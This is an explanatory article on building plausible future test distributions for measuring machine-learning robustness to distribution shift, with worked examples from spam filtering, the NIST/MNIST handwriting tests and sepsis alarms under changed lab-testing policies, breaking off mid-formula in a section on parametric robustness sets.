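# Building Plausible Future Test Distributions to Evaluate Robustness to Distribution Shift

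## Benchmark splits and plausible future distributions

Developers usually estimate how well a machine-learning model will handle new cases by setting aside some of their examples at random, training the model on the rest, and counting its mistakes on those set aside. The estimate is reliable as long as new cases come from the same sources, in the same proportions, as the old ones. But sources and proportions often change, as when hospitals buy new scanners, fraudsters change their wording, or a product launched in one country starts to sell in another. Such changes are called distribution shift, and a model is robust to a shift if it still performs well after it.

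Nobody has test data from the future, so evaluators have to build a stand-in to measure robustness. A plausible future test distribution describes what the inputs and correct answers might look like later, precisely enough to measure a model on it. Evaluators usually consider more than one. The robustness set is the collection of all the distributions an evaluator treats as plausible.

### The basic terms, with a spam filter

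Take a filter that sorts email. The input X is a message and the correct answer Y is "spam" or "genuine". A distribution gives the relative frequency of every possible combination of the two, which mathematicians write as P(X, Y). It splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X) is how common each kind of message is. P(Y | X) is how often a given message turns out to be spam.

Suppose one message in ten is a parcel notice ("your delivery is waiting, click here"), 5% of these notices are fraudulent, and the filter lets all parcel notices through. On all other mail, it errs 1% of the time. The loss measures how bad a prediction is, and here it is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The average loss is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.4%.

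In December the share of parcel notices rises to 40 percent. The average loss becomes 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.6%, although the filter is the same and any particular message is as likely to be spam as it was in June. This is a covariate shift, or X-shift, because P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same.

If the share of parcel notices returns to one in ten, but fraudsters copy the courier's template so well that 40 percent of these notices are fraudulent, the average loss is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1% = 4.9%. This is a Y|X-shift, because the inbox looks the same as before but the right answer for the same text has changed.

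An evaluator can estimate both figures from the old mail by reweighting, also known as importance sampling, which weights each kind of message by its new frequency divided by its old one. For December, each parcel notice gets a weight of 4 (0.4 / 0.1) and every other message gets 2/3 (0.6 / 0.9). For the fraud wave, each fraudulent notice gets a weight of 8 and each genuine one about 0.63. If the filter's owner expands into Portugal and the old mail contains no Portuguese, the old frequency is zero and the weight is undefined. Reweighting can't account for cases outside the old distribution's support, which is the set of cases that can occur under that distribution.

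*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) describes each image by a list of attributes, such as shape and colour. It bases its experiments on the assumption that a shift changes how common each combination of attributes is, but not what the images with that combination look like. If red hearts are rare in training and common in the test, reweighting the existing images can correct for the difference. If the training set has only red and blue shapes and the test adds green ones, reweighting doesn't help, and the evaluator needs new images or a way to generate them.

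### What a random split guarantees

A benchmark split is a fixed division of collected data into a training part and a test part. If the split is random, both parts follow the same distribution. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) states the textbook result that the average loss on the test part is then an unbiased estimate of the expected loss on new samples, provided that those samples also come from that distribution.

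The estimate has a known margin of error. For an observed error rate ν on n independent test examples, Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, use the standard formula

ν ± z √(ν(1 − ν) / n)

where z is about 2 for 95 percent confidence. A hundred mistakes in 10,000 examples give 1% ± 0.2%. With a million examples the margin shrinks to ± 0.02%.

That formula depends only on the error rate and the number of examples, not on where next year's cases will come from. A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of the loss under the old conditions, but if conditions have changed, the loss on new cases may be different.

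### The NIST handwriting test

In 1992, the US Census Bureau wanted to know whether machines could read handwritten forms, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organised a public comparison. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) reports that participants could train on characters from 2,100 Census field workers. The test characters came from 500 high school students, who filled in the forms as a short exercise in class.

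LeCun, Jackel and colleagues report in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* that many competitors had achieved error rates below 1 percent on digits they held back from the training data, and were "distressed" to do much worse on the official test. The best of the four systems from AT&T Bell Laboratories, where LeCun's group worked, misread 3.16 percent of the test digits. About half of all systems stayed under 5 percent. Wilkinson and colleagues give the AT&T figure a margin of ± 0.29, which they calculated from the scatter in error rates across ten blocks of the test set. That margin accounts for differences between one batch of students and another. A similar calculation on the Census workers' digits would not have revealed that the systems would do much worse on the students' digits.

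The training and test sets differed in several ways, and not all of these are the same kind of shift. The students were probably less careful than employees who had chosen to return a form to their employer, so untidy shapes were more common in the test set, which is an X-shift. The European seven with a crossbar was also far more frequent in the test set. When Kodak added crossed sevens to the training data and changed nothing else, its error fell from 4.7 to 4.1 percent. NIST had also used different software to cut the characters out of the two sets of forms, and the program for the Census workers' forms failed on many more characters. If it failed mostly on difficult characters, it removed many of the hard cases from the training set.

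Changing the software that cuts out the digits can even change P(Y | X), the distribution of labels for a given image, while people's handwriting stays the same. In an older set of postal digits, LeCun and colleagues found sevens cut down to just the vertical stroke, so images that any reader would call a 1 were labeled 7.

LeCun's group responded by repartitioning the data. They put the digits of 250 students into a new training set and those of the other 250 into a new test set, then added digits from Census workers until each set had 60,000 images. They used only 10,000 of the test images. The resulting dataset is MNIST (Modified NIST), for decades the standard first exercise in image recognition. The group repartitioned the data because their methods tuned a model's complexity to the data, which only works if training and test data share a distribution. In *MNIST handwritten digit database*,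 LeCun gives a more general version of the same reason, that sensible conclusions require a result that does not depend on which samples landed in which set.

That was a reasonable decision for comparing learning algorithms, but it removed the one thing the NIST test had measured, which was performance on a population absent from the training data. Wilkinson and colleagues thought the students' attitude was probably closer to that of the general public filling in a Census form, which arguably made the students the more relevant population.

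The half-and-half mixture is also a choice, and it affects the score. Yadav and Bottou traced the 10,000 test images back to their writers and found that students wrote 5,001 and just 48 Census employees wrote the other 4,999. The employees' digits are very clean and contribute little to the total error, so an MNIST error of 1 percent corresponds to about 2 percent on students' digits and near zero on Census employees' digits. Yadav and Bottou also reconstructed the 50,000 test images that MNIST's makers had never distributed. A network with an error rate of 0.82 percent on the public 10,000 had an error rate of 1.08 percent on the reconstructed images. Twenty-five years of reuse may have made the public test set look slightly too easy, though the ranking of classifiers stayed largely the same.

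To test digit classifiers on a practical task, Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, assembled NIST digits into 10,000 valid US ZIP Codes, each in a single person's handwriting. Her best classifier misread 0.83 percent of single MNIST digits. If errors were independent and occurred at the same rate in ZIP Codes, it would get 1 − (1 − 0.0083)⁵ = 4.1 percent of the five-digit codes wrong, but it got only 2.99 percent wrong. Wagstaff saw the same pattern with another classifier and suggests that digit frequencies contribute, since 1, 2, 7 and 9 are the most common digits in the MNIST test set, while 0, 3, 4 and 5 are the most common in ZIP Codes. The mix of writers probably matters too. Going by the published writer counts, students wrote only about one in seven of the ZIP Codes, compared with half of the MNIST test digits. A distribution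 shift can therefore also make a model perform better than expected, and evaluators who expect only worse performance will misread some results.

### Four kinds of test

Evaluators can split data by where or when it was collected instead of at random. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, did this with photographs of shop fronts from Google StreetView. The training images were taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new camera system. Each test set changed only one of these attributes, using photographs from 2017, from 2018, from an old camera, or from France. Changing the year or the camera made little difference, but the error rate roughly doubled on the French photographs for every training method they tried. Because only one attribute changed at a time, they could attribute the increase to the country, which was not possible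 with earlier test sets that varied several attributes together. The experiment did not test other countries, such as Japan, or combined changes, such as French photographs taken with the old camera.

Another approach is to alter the inputs. ImageNet-C, a benchmark from the same period, applies simulated noise, blur, weather and JPEG compression to ordinary photographs. Everyone tests on the same altered images, so results are easy to compare. The images also keep their original labels, because the alterations don't change what object is shown. However, the benchmark covers only the alterations its designers thought of and could program.

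In a parametrised family, the evaluator writes the change as a formula with an adjustable number, the shift parameter δ, where zero means no change. In the spam example, δ could be the increase in the share of parcel notices. The average loss is then 1.4% + 4% × δ, which gives the earlier figure of 2.6% for December, when δ = 0.3. The evaluator can use the same formula to calculate the loss for any December from mild to extreme, including ones that have never happened.

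| Kind of test | What varies | Who chose it | Can severity be adjusted? | What a good score permits one to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Only which examples chance puts in the test part | Whoever collected the data, often without thinking of it as a choice | No | The model will do about as well on new cases from the same source |
| Split by site or time | Everything that differs between the places or periods, known or unknown | The evaluator picks the dividing line; events supply the difference | Only by picking a more distant site or a longer gap | The model coped with this particular change |
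| Fixed set of altered inputs | The listed alterations, such as blur or noise | The benchmark's designers, in advance and for all users | Only among the levels the designers prepared | The model tolerates these alterations at these strengths |
| Parametrised family | The mechanisms that the evaluator writes into the formula | The evaluator, who has to defend both the formula and its range | Yes, continuously | Loss stays below a stated figure across the whole range, if the formula describes the change correctly |

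The conclusion in the last row is the strongest, but it also depends on the most assumptions. A split by site includes whatever differed between two hospitals, even differences nobody would have thought to write down, while a formula contains only what its author put there. Each method partly makes up for the other's weakness, so a careful evaluator would want both.

Much of the published work on the middle two rows dates from 2019 to 2021. Its best-known product is WILDS, a collection of datasets split by attributes such as hospital and country, which is now mainly of historical interest. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) noted in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that most of the image datasets in this tradition cover a single kind of shift, which makes them rather inflexible. For language models, researchers now sort test items by date and measure how well scores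 on older items predict scores on newer ones. Thomas and colleagues did so with 19 open models and 12 datasets. LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, allows the same comparison. Standard language-model benchmarks still often pool items from many years into one score.

### Why nobody can test everything

Evaluators have to choose which conditions to test because there are too many combinations to test them all. Even a short list of twenty yes-or-no driving conditions (dark or light, wet or dry, roadworks or none, and so on) gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and a hundred test drives for each would come to about 105 million drives.

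Each mixture of these combinations, say 30 percent dark and wet, 10 percent dark and dry, and so on, is also a distribution, so there are infinitely many distributions. Suppose an evaluator could measure the loss on every combination and wanted to find the worst-case loss, the highest average loss on any distribution in the set. With no limit on the mixtures, this is the loss on the single worst combination, because a mixture's average loss can't exceed the loss on the worst combination in it. The evaluation would then depend entirely on how the car handles, for example, a horse on an icy bridge in fog with one headlamp out. If P(Y | X) can also change without limit, every classifier has a worst-case loss of 100 percent, because one can always imagine a distribution in which all its answers are wrong.

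So the set of test distributions needs limits. Yu and colleagues treat this as a requirement because no model can generalise to a test distribution completely unlike its training distribution, and a model can hardly handle even all the reasonable shifts at once.

Engineers of automated vehicles impose one such limit through the operational design domain, a stated range of conditions to which a claim about the system applies. These may include particular cities, road types, weather and traffic. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) treat this range as part of the claim and hold that any conclusion beyond it needs additional evidence. They apply this even to comparatively strong evidence, such as a study of 7.14 million miles that Waymo's robotaxis drove without a human driver. That study's comparison with human drivers is valid only as far as geography,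 road conditions and the design domain match.

A design domain that fixes six of the twenty conditions reduces the number of possible combinations to 16,384. But it only specifies which combinations can occur, not how often each one does. Two taxi services can have the same design domain even if one drives mostly at noon and the other mostly after the bars close. Their distributions differ, and their accident rates may too. An evaluator still has to decide which mixtures inside the domain are plausible.

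### Seven steps

That decision differs for a sepsis alarm, a climate model and a chatbot, but the work has the same seven steps. A machine that reads digits on Census forms is a small example of how they work.

1. State the claim. "This reader gets at most 3 percent of digits wrong on returned Census forms." The sentence fixes the model, the loss, the domain and the threshold. Lin and colleagues propose a written "evaluation contract" for this purpose, which sets down the assumptions before anyone interprets the data.

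2. List what can change. Candidates here are the care people take, the share of crossed sevens, the pens, the layout of the form and the software that cuts out characters. Each belongs to a mechanism, meaning one part of the process that produces the data, which can change while the rest stays as it was.

3. Decide what stays fixed. Say that the form and the software stay the same, and that careful and careless writers each go on writing as they do now. Only their proportions change. If nothing stayed fixed, old data would have no bearing on the future at all, so every robustness claim contains an assumption of this sort, whether or not its author wrote it down.

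4. Parametrise. Let δ be the share of digits from careless writers, with zero for the training data. Take an error rate of 1 percent on careful writers and 4 percent on careless ones, round figures not far from those of the NIST test. The average loss is 1% + 3% × δ.

5. Bound the parameter. If δ can go up to 0.5, the loss reaches 2.5 percent and the claim holds. If δ can go up to 1, the loss reaches 4 percent and the claim fails. The reader is the same machine in both cases, and the verdict depends on the bound alone. This is where the word "plausible" has to earn its place, ideally with evidence on how far such shares have moved in the past.

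6. Produce the data. An evaluator can reweight recorded examples, hold back part of them, alter them, simulate new ones or go out and collect some. The support narrows the options. A file that contains only careful writers has no careless digits to weight up, so somebody has to visit a school.

7. Summarise. The candidates are the worst-case loss, an average over the range, or a curve of loss against δ.

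The last step can change which model looks better. Wagstaff sorted the ZIP Code errors by region, using the first two digits of each code. Her best neural network misread 3 percent of codes nationwide, while a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, misread 7 percent. In their worst regions, their error rates were 8 and 13 percent. The network did better on both measures, but in the region that covers Colorado and Wyoming, its error rate was 5 percentage points higher than the support vector machine's, a difference that only the regional figures show.

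## A sepsis model when hospitals order more tests

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each hour of delayed treatment can reduce survival by 8 percent, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, so some hospitals run software that monitors patient records and raises an alarm. Its inputs include blood test results, and doctors decide whom to test. If a hospital starts testing twice as many people, the software receives different data even though the patients are the same.

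Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness to Dataset Shift*, proposed a way to estimate how much worse a model could perform under such a change, using one hospital's records. A revised version is titled *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2021). The evaluator specifies only which mechanism may change and by how much, and an algorithm searches the records for the version of that change that most worsens the model's performance. With the Census digit reader, by contrast, the evaluator had to know beforehand that careless writers' digits were harder to read.

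### Fixed and changeable variables

The evaluator first sorts everything in the patient record, including the correct answer, into three groups. Z holds the variables whose distribution stays as it was. W holds those whose distribution may change among patients with the same Z. V is whatever remains. The distribution then splits into three factors:

P(V, W, Z) = P(V | W, Z) × P(W | Z) × P(Z)

Only the middle factor changes. In the sepsis study, W is whether a doctor ordered a given test, and Z is the patient's age, sex and true sepsis status. V contains the vital signs and test results. If Z is empty and W contains all the model's inputs, the shift is an ordinary covariate shift.

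Including the correct answer in Z lets the evaluator describe a change that a covariate shift can't express. Suppose 20 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, and doctors order a lactate test (a blood test used in diagnosing sepsis) for 12 of them and for 98 of the other 980. Of the 110 tested patients, 11 percent have sepsis. If doctors begin to test twice as many of the patients without sepsis, only 12 of the 208 tested patients, or 6 percent, have it. A lactate order in the record is now a weaker sign of sepsis, so the relation between input and answer has changed. A model that learned to treat the order as a warning will raise too many alarms.

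### The worst subgroup of a given size

The evaluator also chooses a proportion, 1 − α. The robustness set consists of all subgroups that contain this proportion of the patients and have the same mix of Z as the full data. If μ(W, Z) is the model's average loss on patients with given values of W and Z, the worst-case loss is

R(α) = max over h of [1 / (1 − α)] × E[h(W, Z) × μ(W, Z)]

subject to E[h(W, Z) | Z = z] = 1 − α for every z, with h between 0 and 1.

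E is the average over the recorded patients, and h is the share of each kind of patient that goes into the subgroup. The constraint requires the subgroup to include the same proportion of 40-year-old women without sepsis, of 70-year-old men with sepsis, and so on. At α = 0 the subgroup contains every patient, and as α grows it shrinks and can differ more from the full data.

This is reweighting, as in the spam example, with h / (1 − α) as the weight. No weight can exceed 1 / (1 − α), so when the subgroup is half of the patients, no kind of patient can become more than twice as common. Other methods can limit the distance between two distributions, but capping the weights has the advantage that the worst distribution is a group of recorded patients whom the evaluator can examine.

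Take two age groups of 100 patients each. In both, doctors test 20 patients, on whom the model has an average loss of 0.5, and leave 80 untested, with an average loss of 0.1. The overall average is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. For the worst half of each age group, the algorithm keeps all the tested patients and fills the remaining places with untested ones:

| In each age group | Patients | Average loss | Share kept (h) | Patients kept |
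|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 20 |
| Untested | 80 | 0.1 | 0.375 | 30 |

The worst-case loss is (20 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.1) / 50 = 0.26. The testing rate has risen from 20 to 40 percent, and each age group still makes up half the patients.

The constraint makes no difference to this result because the two age groups are alike. It would matter if the model did worse on older patients, with losses of 0.6 (tested) and 0.2 (untested), against 0.4 and 0 for younger patients. The overall average is still 0.18, and the worst half of each age group still gives 0.26. Without the constraint, the algorithm would keep all 40 tested patients and 60 untested older ones, for a loss of 0.32. But 80 percent of that subgroup is older, so the higher loss mostly reflects a hospital with older patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. When they let all the patient characteristics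 change, the worst subgroup had a very different age distribution. When they let only test ordering change, ages stayed close to the original.

### Estimating the loss from real records

The example needs only a few averages. Real records may contain only one 67-year-old man with sepsis and a lactate test, and the loss on a single prediction for him is a poor estimate of the average loss on people like him. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore fit two auxiliary models. One predicts the average loss μ from W and Z. The other predicts a cut-off for each value of Z, the loss above which a patient belongs to the worst 1 − α of otherwise similar patients.

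Plugging these predictions directly into the formula can bias the estimate. Flexible machine-learning methods need a lot of data to become accurate, and they usually include a penalty that pulls extreme predictions towards the middle. Suppose the auxiliary model predicts a loss of 0.4 for tested patients when the true loss is 0.5. The plug-in estimate for the first example is then (20 × 0.4 + 30 × 0.1) / 50 = 0.22, which is too low.

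The debiased estimator corrects for this by comparing the model's actual loss on the patients above the cut-off with the loss the auxiliary model predicted, and adding the difference. Here the 20 tested patients have an average loss 0.1 higher than predicted, which adds 20 × 0.1 / 50 = 0.04 and brings the estimate back to 0.26. The auxiliary model must predict losses for patients it was not fitted on, because otherwise it might fit their losses too closely, which would hide its error. So the researchers divide the evaluation data into ten parts, fit the auxiliary models on nine, apply them to the tenth, and repeat this for each part.

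The correction doesn't fix mistakes about who belongs in the subgroup, but small mistakes matter little because patients just above the cut-off have nearly the same loss as those just below it. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the error of the whole estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so four times as many patients halve the error. The error shrinks as fast as it would if the true μ and cut-offs were known, and the evaluator can calculate an ordinary confidence interval. Whether a doctor ordered a test is a yes-or-no variable, so many patients tie at the cut-off, which violates one of the conditions. The researchers break the ties by adding random noise of at most 0.00001, which changes the worst-case loss by at most that amount.

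### Two models at Hospital A

The data came from 278,947 emergency-department encounters over four years at one hospital, Hospital A, and 2.1 percent of them involved sepsis. The 17 features were age, sex, and the minimum, maximum and median of five measurements (heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, white blood cell count and lactate). Doctors ordered a white cell count for 73 percent of patients but lactate, the test whose ordering changes in the experiment, for only 11 percent. The researchers set aside 10,000 patients for evaluation. If these resemble the rest, about 1,100 had a lactate test and about 210 had sepsis.

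They compared two random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. They trained the classical model in the ordinary way. For the robust model, they weighted each training patient by one divided by the estimated probability of the doctor's decision to order or not order a lactate test, given the patient's age, sex and sepsis status. Decisions that were unusual for that kind of patient therefore counted more, and lactate orders in the weighted data were roughly unrelated to sepsis. This should keep the model from treating the order itself as a clue.

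To judge which values of α were plausible, the researchers converted them into testing rates. Since no weight can exceed 1 / (1 − α), a testing rate of 11 percent can rise to at most about 0.11 / (1 − α). Medical experts thought that even the most aggressive hospital would test no more than half its patients, which corresponds to α = 0.79, or a subgroup of 21 percent.

The robust model was more accurate at almost every size of shift and stayed above the minimum acceptable accuracy throughout the plausible range. The classical model fell below the minimum once α passed 0.65, which corresponds to a testing rate of around 31 percent by the same formula. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the robust model is safe to use as long as fewer than half of patients get the test, and that the classical model may not be.

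The word "safe" overstates the result, because the minimum was the accuracy of a predictor that answers "no sepsis" for everyone. That predictor is right 97.9 percent of the time at Hospital A but never catches a case. Accuracy also counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which few doctors would do. The experiment is better evidence that the robust model loses less accuracy when doctors order more tests than that anyone should rely on it.

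The choice of Z affected the verdict even more than the choice of α. When the researchers let age, sex and sepsis status change along with test ordering, both models fell below the minimum accuracy after small shifts, and their accuracy was almost identical. An evaluator who had run only this broader test would have rejected both models and missed the difference between them. Part of the drop may simply reflect a higher sepsis rate. A subgroup of 21 percent of patients could include everyone with sepsis, which would raise the rate from 2.1 to 10 percent. A model that always answered "no sepsis" would then be only 90 percent accurate, below the minimum of 97.9 percent.

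### qSOFA and the missing vital signs

The researchers also compared the models with qSOFA, a simple existing bedside score, which they calculated from each patient's breathing rate, systolic blood pressure and level of consciousness. qSOFA uses no blood tests, so ordering more lactate tests can't change anyone's score.

That makes qSOFA a useful check on the method. If more testing were the only change, qSOFA's accuracy should stay the same. If it falls in the worst subgroup instead, the tested patients must have different vital signs from untested patients of the same age, sex and sepsis status, and the reweighting has changed the vital signs along with the testing.

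A shift in P(W | Z) could easily fail to match a real change of testing policy. Subbaswamy and colleagues show in an appendix that the two match only if Z includes the variables that matter to the decision. Their Z has age, sex and sepsis status, but a doctor deciding whether to order a lactate test surely also looks at the patient's heart rate and temperature. If doctors at Hospital A mostly test patients with a racing heart, giving tested patients more weight also gives more weight to patients with a racing heart. A hospital that really tests more freely would be adding tests for patients with slower heart rates, whom its doctors previously didn't test.

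Moving the vital signs into Z could address this, but only measurements taken before the test was ordered qualify, and the data summarise each vital sign over a longer period. A larger Z also leaves fewer comparable patients for each estimate.

### The check at Hospital B

This worst-case estimate was tested against a real shift, which most never are. The researchers had data on 96,574 encounters from a second hospital, Hospital B, where doctors ordered lactate tests for 23 percent of patients rather than the 11 percent at Hospital A. The two hospitals were otherwise similar. Doctors ordered white cell counts about equally often, the age distributions were nearly the same, and 39 percent of patients at Hospital B were female, compared with 42 percent at Hospital A.

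A testing rate of 23 percent corresponds to α = 0.53, or a subgroup of 47 percent (0.11 / 0.47 = 0.234). The researchers expected the classical model's accuracy at Hospital B to be at least the worst-case accuracy for that α, and the two were nearly equal.

A worst case need not come true, and this one probably matched Hospital B closely because W has only two values. Among patients with the same Z, doctors can only order the test more often or less often. Wherever the model does worse on tested patients, the worst case is more testing, which is what Hospital B did. If W included a dozen tests, the worst subgroup could easily have a pattern of orders that no hospital would produce.

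The match is a single comparison, for one model at one size of shift. Both hospitals belong to the same network, so they may share habits and record-keeping that an outside hospital would not. The researchers also chose which α to compare with Hospital B after they knew how often it ordered the test. The result suggests that the method gives about the right loss for a known change in testing, but it can't show that anyone would have predicted the size of that change.

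The sepsis rate also complicates the comparison. The method assumes that this rate stays fixed, but it was 2.8 percent at Hospital B, a third higher than at Hospital A. Answering "no sepsis" every time would be 97.9 percent accurate at Hospital A and 97.2 percent at Hospital B, a drop of 0.7 points unrelated to how the model handles extra tests. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that small changes in accuracy represent large practical differences when a disease is this rare. Some of the model's drop in accuracy at Hospital B could therefore come from the higher sepsis rate. Comparing accuracy separately for patients with and without sepsis would have distinguished this effect from that of the extra tests.

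### Why emergency data cannot stand in for intensive care

Every subgroup consists of patients already in the records, so the method can't test a model on cases outside the support of that data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of intensive care, where events can occur that are impossible in an emergency department. A patient in her second week on a ventilator has no counterpart among people who arrived an hour ago. A model could pass at every value of α on emergency department data and still fail on patients like her.

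Cases that are rare in the data cause a milder form of the same problem. At the edge of the plausible range, the subgroup contains 2,100 of the 10,000 patients (21 percent), but only about 44 of them have sepsis because the constraint preserves the sepsis rate. The confidence intervals widen as α grows, and the researchers advise caution about estimates for large shifts.

### Later uses, and the regulators

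Subbaswamy and colleagues wrote the original paper from the position of an outside reviewer, with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their example. The clearest link to a regulator since then is *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (2024), which FDA staff co-wrote. In it, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues applied the search for a worst subgroup to a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. They built the model themselves to imitate one already in use, trained it at one of five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network, and evaluated it on 60,998 encounters from all five.

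This time they fixed no variables and let the mix of 91 patient characteristics change freely. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who deteriorates than to a random patient who doesn't. The AUROC was 0.986 on all patients and 0.919 on the worst 5 percent. A second algorithm looked for short descriptions of the patients in the worst tenth and found 13 overlapping groups. The model did worst on people with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, with an AUROC of 0.81 on 562 patients. Adding training data from that group largely closed the gap.

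The 2020 paper estimated how bad performance could get if one mechanism changed, while this one used the worst subgroup to identify patients for whom the model already performs poorly. For the second purpose, it matters less whether a hospital could exist with only patients from the worst tenth.

There is little sign that regulators ask companies for this kind of analysis. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023) notes that subgroup analyses in applications generally require evaluators to know beforehand which subgroups matter, such as those defined by age, sex or type of scanner. For sepsis software, the FDA lists missing inputs among the risks to health and names clinical performance testing as one of several ways to address them. That covers absent lab results, but it is a much looser requirement than calculating the worst-case loss over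 a stated range of testing rates.

In April 2026 the FDA cleared a sepsis device from Bayesian Health, a company Saria is affiliated with. Clearance means the agency found the device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It is not evidence that anyone used the worst-case method in the application.

Some newer research predicts a model's loss in one specified target population instead of the worst case. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) does this for a clinical model, using a debiased estimator of the same family. It also allows for selective labels, where the correct answer is recorded only for some patients, such as those a doctor chose to test. This approach suits a developer who already knows where they will deploy the model next.

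## Describing a change in testing policy with two parameters

The worst-subgroup method limits a change in testing only by the size of the subgroup. Within that limit, the algorithm selects which patients get more tests and which get fewer, so it can produce a policy that no hospital would adopt. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) instead writes the change as a formula with parameters that a doctor can discuss, such as how much testing increases overall and how much more it increases for sick patients. The evaluator can then limit each parameter separately.

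### The set and the shift function

A parametric robustness set is a family of distributions P_δ, one for each allowed value of the shift parameter δ. The allowed values must include zero, and P₀ is the training distribution.

The evaluator constructs the other members by changing one mechanism, P(W | Z), and keeping the other mechanisms fixed. In the example below, W is again whether a doctor orders a test, but Z is only whether the patient has the disease.

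For a yes-or-no variable with probability p, the change applies to the log-odds, η = ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, 73 percent has log-odds of 1, and 27 percent has log-odds of −1. The evaluator adds a shift function s(Z; δ):

new log-odds = η(Z) + s(Z; δ), where s(Z; 0) = 0

If s = δ and δ = 1, a patient's chance of a test rises from 27 to 50 percent, or from 73 to 88 percent. The new probability is always between 0 and 1. Shifting log-odds also affects rare and common events more evenly than shifting probabilities. Thams and colleagues compare two events with probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 60 percent. Adding ten percentage points to both would make the rare event a thousand times more common, whereas adding 0.5 to both log-odds gives about 1.6 in 10,000 and 71 percent.

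The choice of shift function determines what kinds of policy the set contains. With Y = 1 for sick patients and Y = 0 for healthy ones, some options are:

| Shift function | Effect on testing |
|---|---|
| δ | The odds of a test change by the same factor for everyone |
| δ₀ + δ₁ × Y | The same, plus an extra change for sick patients |
| δ × η(Z) | Doctors follow their existing preferences more strongly (δ above 0) or more weakly (δ between −1 and 0) |

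The method also works for variables with more than two values, provided that the mechanism belongs to a conditional exponential family. This means that it has the form

P(W | Z) = g(W) × exp(η(Z) × T(W) − h(η(Z)))

Here T(W) is the feature of W that the parameter η acts on, g is a fixed function, and h makes the probabilities add up to one. For a yes-or-no variable, T(W) is W. The condition doesn't restrict yes-or-no variables or categories such as blood type, and η can depend on Z in any way. The condition does restrict continuous variables, because the evaluator has to assume a particular shape for the distribution, such as a normal distribution.

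Some parameters also have a limited range. *Exponential Family Synthetic Controls* (2026) notes that adding a constant to η gives another distribution in the same family only if the new value is still in the allowed range. Suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a rate of 2 patients per hour, so the average wait is 30 minutes. Adding 1 to η lowers the rate to 1 per hour and doubles the average wait. Adding 2 would lower the rate to zero, but an exponential distribution must have a positive rate.

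### The laboratory example

Thams and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated patients, half of whom have a disease. Doctors test 27 percent of the healthy patients and 73 percent of the sick ones, so half of all patients get a test. Test results are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −0.5 for healthy patients and 0.5 for sick ones.

The model's only inputs are whether a patient had a test and, if so, the result L. Among untested patients, 27 percent are sick, so the model predicts that all of them are healthy. Among tested patients, 73 percent are sick, which is a log-odds of 1 before accounting for the result. With these two normal distributions, a result of L adds L to the log-odds. The total is 1 + L, so the model predicts disease whenever L is above −1.

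This makes the model wrong about every untested sick patient and right about every untested healthy one. It misses 7 percent of tested sick patients, whose results fall below −1, and raises a false alarm for 69 percent of tested healthy patients. The false alarms are so common because the model has learned that doctors mostly test sick people. If doctors test a share q₀ of healthy patients and q₁ of sick ones, the average 0/1 loss is

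error = ½ × (1 + 0.69 × q₀ − 0.93 × q₁)

Testing another healthy patient adds 0.69 expected errors, and testing another sick patient removes 0.93.

Thams and colleagues use the shift function δ₀ + δ₁ × Y and first keep δ₁ at zero, so that everyone's odds of a test change by the same factor. They plot cross-entropy, a loss that also depends on how confident each prediction is. The formula above gives the corresponding error rates:

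| δ₀ | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested | All patients tested | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5% | 27% | 16% | 0.391 |
| −1 | 12% | 50% | 31% | 0.308 |
| 0 | 27% | 73% | 50% | 0.252 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 82% | 60% | 0.249 |
| 1 | 50% | 88% | 69% | 0.262 |
| 2 | 73% | 95% | 84% | 0.308 |

A little more testing helps slightly, because it finds sick patients the model would otherwise have classified as healthy. Beyond that, most of the extra tests go to healthy patients and cause false alarms. Reducing testing does more harm than increasing it, and cross-entropy follows the same pattern.

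As with the lactate orders, the same input changes meaning. A patient without a test has a 27 percent chance of being sick at δ₀ = 0 and a 43 percent chance at δ₀ = −2.

An evaluator can choose δ₀ by picking an overall testing rate instead of thinking in log-odds. Thams and colleagues prove that a higher δ₀ always means a higher overall testing rate, so each achievable rate corresponds to exactly one δ₀. The evaluator can ask doctors about a fall in the testing rate from 50 to 31 percent, then use a computer to find the matching value, δ₀ = −1.

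### Reweighting the recorded patients

The error formula needs the model's error rate in each group and the share of patients tested. With real records, the evaluator has to estimate the effect of the shift from patients whose doctors followed the old policy. Reweighting does this with the density ratio, the same new-over-old weight as in the spam example. Only the testing mechanism has changed, so everything else cancels out:

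w = exp(s × O) × (1 + exp(η)) / (1 + exp(η + s))

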